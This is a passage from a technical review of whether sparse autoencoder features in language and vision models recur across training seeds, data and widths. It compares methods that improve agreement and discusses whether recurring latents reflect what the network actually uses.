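The usual agreement scores ignore the order of atoms, so a fixed order can raise them only by changing which atoms are learned. On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs raised average agreement between runs from 0.572 for ordinary TopK SAEs to 0.664, and similarity to the true atoms from 0.479 to 0.814. That experiment also froze latents one by one during training, which the language-model experiments did not do. In a second synthetic test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs agreed about as well as TopK SAEs but reconstructed the data less accurately.

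On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues compared nine seeds of SAEs with 4,096 latents. The order of the latents was fairly reproducible across seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The earliest latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs with random cutoffs, but this advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Over the whole dictionary, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE agreed better. The comparison did not include an ordinary TopK SAE.

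The late latents may disagree between runs because they hardly train. A latent learns only from cutoffs that include it, and fewer cutoffs include the late ones. When Wang and colleagues trained two ordered SAEs with the same seed on different datasets, the average similarity over the full dictionary was 0.8. They suspect that the late latents stayed near their shared starting point. Latents that start from different seeds and barely move would remain dissimilar. Ordered SAEs also train more slowly and reconstruct slightly less accurately.

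### SAEs that train together

*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren et al., 2024) introduces mutual feature regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and adds a penalty proportional to 1 − MMCS (mean max cosine similarity), averaged over all pairs of SAEs. The method is based on the premise that a feature found by several SAEs is more likely to be real. On synthetic data, the similarity of matched atoms in two ordinary SAEs had a correlation of 0.625 with their similarity to true features.

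Some latents closely matched each other across SAEs but matched no true feature, which partly explains why the correlation was not higher. These latents were rarely active. Some runs had about 15 of them per SAE and others about 5, although the runs differed only in their random start. Marks and colleagues could usually recognize the bad starts within 100 training steps by their many inactive latents, so their method also restarts an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive.

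High agreement within a jointly trained group would be weak evidence that training converges, because the SAEs in the group are trained directly to agree. A fair test of mutual feature regularization would be to train two groups separately and compare SAEs from different groups. Marks and colleagues do not report such a test.

Training SAEs together did affect reconstruction. With five SAEs on the first MLP layer of GPT-2, with k from 6 to 30, joint training lowered the error by 17.5% at k = 6 but raised it by 8.6% at k = 30, compared with training each SAE separately. (The paper gives 21.21% and 7.89% because it divides by the new error instead of the old one.) When the reconstructions were substituted into GPT-2, the jointly trained SAEs gave somewhat better predictions at every k, but the loss was still at least 9.4, compared with 3.12 for the unmodified model. The SAEs had trained on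 only 2 million tokens, so the results may not apply to well-trained ones.

### Training on the model's own text

Some disagreement between runs might come from training on text that the language model handles poorly. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the SAEs in *FaithfulSAE* on text that each model generated itself, prompted only with the marker that begins a document. They trained TopK SAEs from two seeds and counted an atom as shared if its one-to-one match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

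For Pythia-2.8B, runs shared 29% of their atoms when trained on text the model had generated, compared with 13% to 22% for three datasets of instructions and answers. Text generated by the smaller Pythia-1.4B gave 23%, which suggests that a close match between the text and the model matters. For Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text and two of the instruction datasets each gave about 71%.

The advantage disappeared in comparisons with ordinary web text, which are more relevant because most SAEs train on such text. Training on the model's own text gave lower agreement than training on the Pile for all five models tested, with 18% instead of 22% for Llama 3.2 3B, for example. It gave higher agreement than FineWeb only for GPT-2, and by less than one percentage point. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already diverse enough to cover what these models have learned. Their method had other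 benefits, including fewer latents that fire often on random token sequences in five of seven models.

### Combining several SAEs

Ensembles use the differences between runs instead of trying to remove them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tests two kinds. Naive bagging trains SAEs from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions. If two reconstructions of an input have errors of (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.3), each has a squared error of 0.1, but their average has an error of (0.1, 0.1) and a squared error of 0.02. Boosting trains SAEs in sequence, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct, and adds their outputs.

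Both methods are equivalent to concatenating the separate dictionaries into one. Gadgil and colleagues compare ensembles with a single SAE of the same total width and similar sparsity, on three language models. They report that the ensembles have better reconstruction and stability, which they measure by the highest cosine similarity between atoms from different training runs.

Bagging's better stability does not mean that the individual SAEs have converged. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, many latents from one run that were missing from a second appeared in a third. Combining several of those dictionaries would therefore raise the match rate without changing any atoms. An ensemble may cover more of the features that a network represents, but it takes several times as much compute to train, and each input uses latents from every member. Bagging also stores many features more than once.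 Boosting reduces this duplication, but its members must run one after another.

### How the results compare

The results for signed latents are the easiest to interpret of those on real activations. The SAEs had different seeds but the same number of latents, and both atoms and codes agreed better across seeds. The other methods changed the number of live latents, were tested without an ordinary baseline, or had no reported independent comparison. The scores below use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

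| Method | Data | Measure of agreement | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed latents | Pythia-160M | Average absolute cosine, one-to-one | 0.813 to 0.873 | Error up 7% |
| Signed latents and overlap penalty | Pythia-160M | Average absolute cosine, one-to-one | 0.813 to 0.858 | Error up 8% |
| Signed latents, overlap penalty and multistep encoder | Pythia-160M | Average absolute cosine, one-to-one | 0.813 to 0.797 | Longer training; worse removal of spurious correlations |
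| Weight penalty | Pythia-70M | Live latents matched by both encoder and decoder | Under 2% to about 35% | About 90% of latents lost at k = 40 |
| Aligned training | Gemma-2-2B | Average distance to nearest atom | Lower throughout training | Mixed results on spurious correlations |
| Ordered latents | Synthetic, 100 features | Average cosine, one-to-one | 0.572 to 0.664 | More computation |
| Ordered latents | Gemma-2-2B | Average cosine, one-to-one | Below Matryoshka SAEs overall, above the random-cutoff version for early latents | More computation; slightly higher error |
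| Mutual feature regularization | GPT-2 | None between independent runs | Unknown | Several SAEs to train; higher error at larger k |
| Model's own text | Llama 3.2 3B | Atoms with a one-to-one match of at least 0.7 | 18%, against 22% with the Pile | Text generation |
| Ensembles | Three language models | Highest cosine with atoms from other runs | Higher than one SAE of equal total width | Several SAEs to train and run |

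## Whether a recurring feature belongs to the model

Researchers care about agreement between runs mainly because they hope a latent found from many seeds is something the network uses. Inferring this from agreement requires several conditions to hold. The matched latents must represent the same thing in both runs. Their shared direction must come from the activations and not from something else the runs have in common, such as the starting weights or the sparsity penalty. The pattern in the activations must come from what the network learned, since the input text has patterns of its own. Finally, later layers must use that direction.

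Because any of these steps can fail, a latent can recur without being real, or be real without recurring. In synthetic data, a latent is real if its atom is a ground-truth feature. In a trained network, it is real if later layers compute with its direction, which is much harder to check.

| | Recurs across seeds | Does not recur |
|---|---|---|
| **Real** | A common feature that every run learns | A rare feature that only some runs have room for |
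| **Not real** | A mixture of features that the sparsity penalty favors in every run | A latent that barely moved from its random start |

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Song and colleagues had a language model write explanations for matched latents from two runs on Pythia-160M, then rate each pair's explanations for similarity on a scale of 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while groups of pairs with lower cosine similarity averaged between 1.7 and 4.1.

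### Runs that agree on a mixture

Suppose a network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Dogs are animals, so inputs about dogs activate both features. If every active feature has a coefficient of 1, the data contain only the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1).

With the true atoms, the code for a dog input is (1, 1), which adds 2 to the L1 penalty. An SAE that replaces the dog atom with (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same input with a single coefficient of 1.41. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one atom for animals and one for the mixture. Every run that reached this optimum would learn the same two atoms, and neither would be the dog atom. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, so the runs would agree because of the penalty.

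*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof of this kind from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. The proof shows that the best dictionary for two nested features has one atom for the parent and one for the joint direction.

Mixtures also occur in practice. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns texts into vectors. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and characters from the Transformers franchise. The SAE with 131,072 latents had more specific latents for these meanings. Peng and colleagues think that small SAEs combine correlated features to save space. Two small SAEs with different seeds are both short of space, so they could learn the same combination.

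Setting k too low could have a similar effect. Song and colleagues warn that when runs agree closely but reconstruct poorly, they may be consistently learning an incomplete set of features.

### Two hundred runs that missed the true dictionary

Plascencia measured when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them. The data had 256 ground-truth features in 64 dimensions, with about four to eight active in each input. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in ten settings, with 20 seeds each. Full recovery required every feature to have its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

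None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none learned a mixture that met the study's definition of a merge. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the median similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, while random atoms would give about 0.34. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. In one setting, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on a typical input, compared with eight true features.

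Plascencia calls this outcome the "diffuse phase" and describes it as reproducible. The evidence is that, across seeds, the final losses agreed to three decimal places and the summary statistics were similar. Plascencia doesn't report comparing atoms between runs.

Two runs can have similar statistics without having learned similar atoms. If each run has an atom with a similarity of 0.73 to the same true feature, the similarity between those two atoms can be anywhere from about 0.06 to 1. The runs may therefore have learned the same wrong atoms, or different ones that worked equally well. Plascencia published final weights for at least six of the ten settings, so it would be easy to check which happened in those.

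The paper's conclusion describes every atom as staying away from every true feature, but in 44 runs at least one atom matched a true feature. Of the 215 matches, roughly 185 came from the one setting with 512 latents, at about nine per run. If the same nine features were matched in each of those runs, they would be both recurring and real.

More training didn't help; doubling the number of updates in one setting only moved the median similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. None of another 3,300 runs with a standard minibatch optimizer achieved full recovery either, although a third of them couldn't have, because they had only 128 latents. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the data or the optimization path caused the failures. All the runs used the same true dictionary and a plain L1 design, and the problem was hard. On Tang and colleagues' easier benchmark, TopK SAEs achieved full recovery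 at k = 32.

### Real features that fail to recur

The features recovered by Song and colleagues' overwide SAE probably did recur across runs, even though it scored 0.95 for recovery and only 0.77 for agreement. If two runs each have an atom with a similarity of 0.95 to the same true feature, and their errors are unrelated, the two atoms have a similarity of about 0.95², or 0.90. With 80 such pairs among the SAE's 160 latents, an overall average of 0.77 implies that the other 80 pairs average about 0.64, so most of the disagreement would be among the surplus latents.

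An SAE that is too narrow can miss real features. Song and colleagues tested SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 true features. If each run had perfectly learned a random 80 of these features, only 10% of the features in one run would have appeared in another, even though all of them were real. The actual SAEs didn't learn perfect features, so inaccurate atoms and differences in which features each run learned could both have lowered the agreement between runs.

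The choice isn't random in practice, because training favors common features. Song and colleagues tested this with 400,000 true features of very unequal frequency and only 1,000 latents. The more often a pair of matched latents fired, the more similar their atoms were. Two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M showed the same pattern:

| Activations per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average cosine similarity |
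|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A rare feature's failure to recur is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't belong to the model. Song and colleagues point out that preferring consistent features could lead researchers to overlook low-resource languages, minority groups and infrequent behaviors. Frequency doesn't determine recurrence, though. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active latents tended to appear in all nine of their runs, but many latents found in only one run fired more often than the average latent found in all nine.

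### Networks with random weights

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether a result depends on anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (previously titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several versions that had random weights. In one version, they drew each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings and randomized everything else.

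A language model then explained 100 latents from each SAE and used each explanation to judge which tokens activate the latent. In the larger models, the explanations worked about as well with random weights as with trained ones. They performed close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself supplies much of the structure. If the input to a layer is x = Af, multiplying it by random weights W gives

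Wx = (WA)f.

The atoms change, but the sparse code f still fits. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. It is unclear from the study which effect matters more.

The latents from trained and random models did differ in complexity. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Heap and colleagues stress that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones.

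Agreement between seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones much better. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiment on a version with random weights. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although automated explanations could still score highly. At least in this experiment, stability therefore depended on the network's training, and using the same text, SAE design and settings wasn't enough to produce it.

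Why stability collapsed is less clear. If random weights only pass on the structure of the text, the most common text features should still recur. One possibility is that an untrained network doesn't place related words near each other. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and the SAE had 16,384 latents, so each run may have grouped tokens differently. Another is that k = 64 was far too high for activations that depend mostly on one token, since surplus active latents also make dictionaries less reproducible. Repeating the control at several values of k would help distinguish these explanations. Heap and colleagues' version with trained word embeddings would be a harder test, because it keeps some of what the network learned.

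Even if stability requires a trained network, the stable latents might not be the network's own units. All the runs on trained GPT-2 used the same text and sparsity objective, and training could shape the activations so that this objective produces the same convenient mixtures of those units every time. Bhalla and colleagues' comparison gives some reason for concern, since the atoms of SAEs with different designs aligned only weakly.

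### Changing the data and the width

Peng and colleagues varied the training data, which most studies of random seeds hold fixed. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of atoms had a match in an SAE trained on another collection, at a similarity threshold of 0.7. Principal components matched less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%. Some of the collections overlapped, which could explain some of the matches between SAEs.

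Features also persisted across widths. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. The result was similar on two embedding models.

They had predicted both results from a theorem. Suppose the activations really are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms, and atom i is active with probability pᵢ. Let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for every atom outside the m most common. Under regularity conditions, and with the right sparsity, any dictionary of width m whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible contains a close match for every atom that satisfies

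pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. Common atoms should therefore survive changes in width and in data, while rare ones come and go. This would explain how SAEs can differ so much and still contain real features.

If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the theorem's guarantee covers on the order of √m atoms, or about 64 for m = 4,096. Roughly 2,900 atoms persisted in the experiments. These results support the theory but don't prove that the atoms exist, because different collections of text can share the correlations that produce mixtures. The experiments also didn't test whether the embedding models use the recurring directions.

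### Comparing the effects of matched latents

Li's test comes closer to testing whether a model uses a feature. It compares how removing each of two matched latents changes a vision model's output. Each of the three settings below has 2,560 pairs from five SAEs. A strong match has a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the atoms and the encoder rows.

| Model and layer | Latents | Pairs with similar effects | Strong matches with similar effects | Latents with similar effects in all four other runs |
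|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% | 58% |

No weak match passed in these settings, and some matches with similar weights also failed. The least sparse SAEs, which averaged 552 active latents per image token, had the lowest results.

Li also checked whether a poorly matched latent had been split among several latents in the other run. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched latents, and a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE reproduced the effect of at most 11 of them. This is evidence against simple splitting. It doesn't rule out rotated atoms within a shared space, because even then a weighted sum of the contributions from one set of atoms generally couldn't reproduce the contribution of a single atom from the other set.

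Random atoms never passed, but they are a weak control because their directions are too different. A better control was to train the second SAE on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed, so the agreement depends on more than the data's covariance. Standard scores, by contrast, barely distinguish random atoms from trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs whose decoders stayed close to their random start preserved a language model's predictions about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs.

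A pair of latents that passes Li's test has a reproducible effect, but the network may not use the latent as a unit. If both runs had learned the same mixture of animal and dog features, removing it would change the output in the same way, even if later layers used the two features separately. The effects could also be very small, since a latent qualified for the test if removing it changed the output by at least 0.01%. For language models, Gerasimov and colleagues' masking test gives some evidence that stable latents matter, but it measured groups of latents, so it does not show whether any single one is a natural unit.

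### Two readings of the evidence

Paulo and Belrose tested the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify, for example, that the model will never lie. That hope assumes that one objective list exists. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may be out of reach, but object to treating instability as inevitable, citing the high agreement between their TopK SAEs. They want researchers to report average agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Two or three runs are usually enough to estimate this average. They argue that circuits built from features that change between runs are hard to validate, and that claims about causes or safety need measured stability. For a single applied project, they accept that longer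 training may be a better use of compute, provided researchers say they haven't measured consistency.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A decomposition can be both pragmatic and reproducible, as the animal–dog mixture shows, so high agreement doesn't refute Paulo and Belrose. The low overlap they found doesn't show that every feature is arbitrary either, since some latents recur in nearly every run. Song and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can't replace tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the network. Agreement is most useful as a screening test. Low agreement shows that a dictionary as a whole is not the only one the method could have produced, but the later steps of the inference still need to be checked even when agreement is high.

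### Which uses need a unique dictionary

Exhaustive audits are the most demanding use, because an auditor who finds no deception feature in the dictionary can conclude that the model has none only if they know the dictionary is complete. Running several SAEs helps only if the missing feature is fairly reproducible. Nine independent runs would all miss a feature with a 50% chance of appearing in each run only 0.2% of the time, but they would all miss one with a 5% chance 63% of the time. Audits often look for rare behaviors, and rare features are the least likely to recur. Even a feature that the model uses constantly could be missing from every run if the SAEs always learn it as part of a mixture.

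Comparing two models through their dictionaries is also risky without a baseline. Two SAEs trained on the same model can differ in half their latents, so a latent found in only one model's dictionary may be due to the SAE's seed rather than the model. Training several SAEs with different seeds on each model would show how much difference to expect by chance.

Researchers can use a dictionary to find hypotheses even if it isn't unique. If one run contains a latent for legal citations, they can check what it responds to on new text and test its effect by intervening on the network. The result is just as valid if another run lacks that latent. But they can't assume they have found every hypothesis worth testing from one run.

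A latent used to monitor for a particular kind of request is useful if it fires reliably on those requests and rarely on others, which researchers can measure with labeled examples. As long as they keep using the same SAE, it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced. If they retrain the SAE, they have to find the corresponding latent and test it again, because latents with closely matching atoms can still fire on different inputs.
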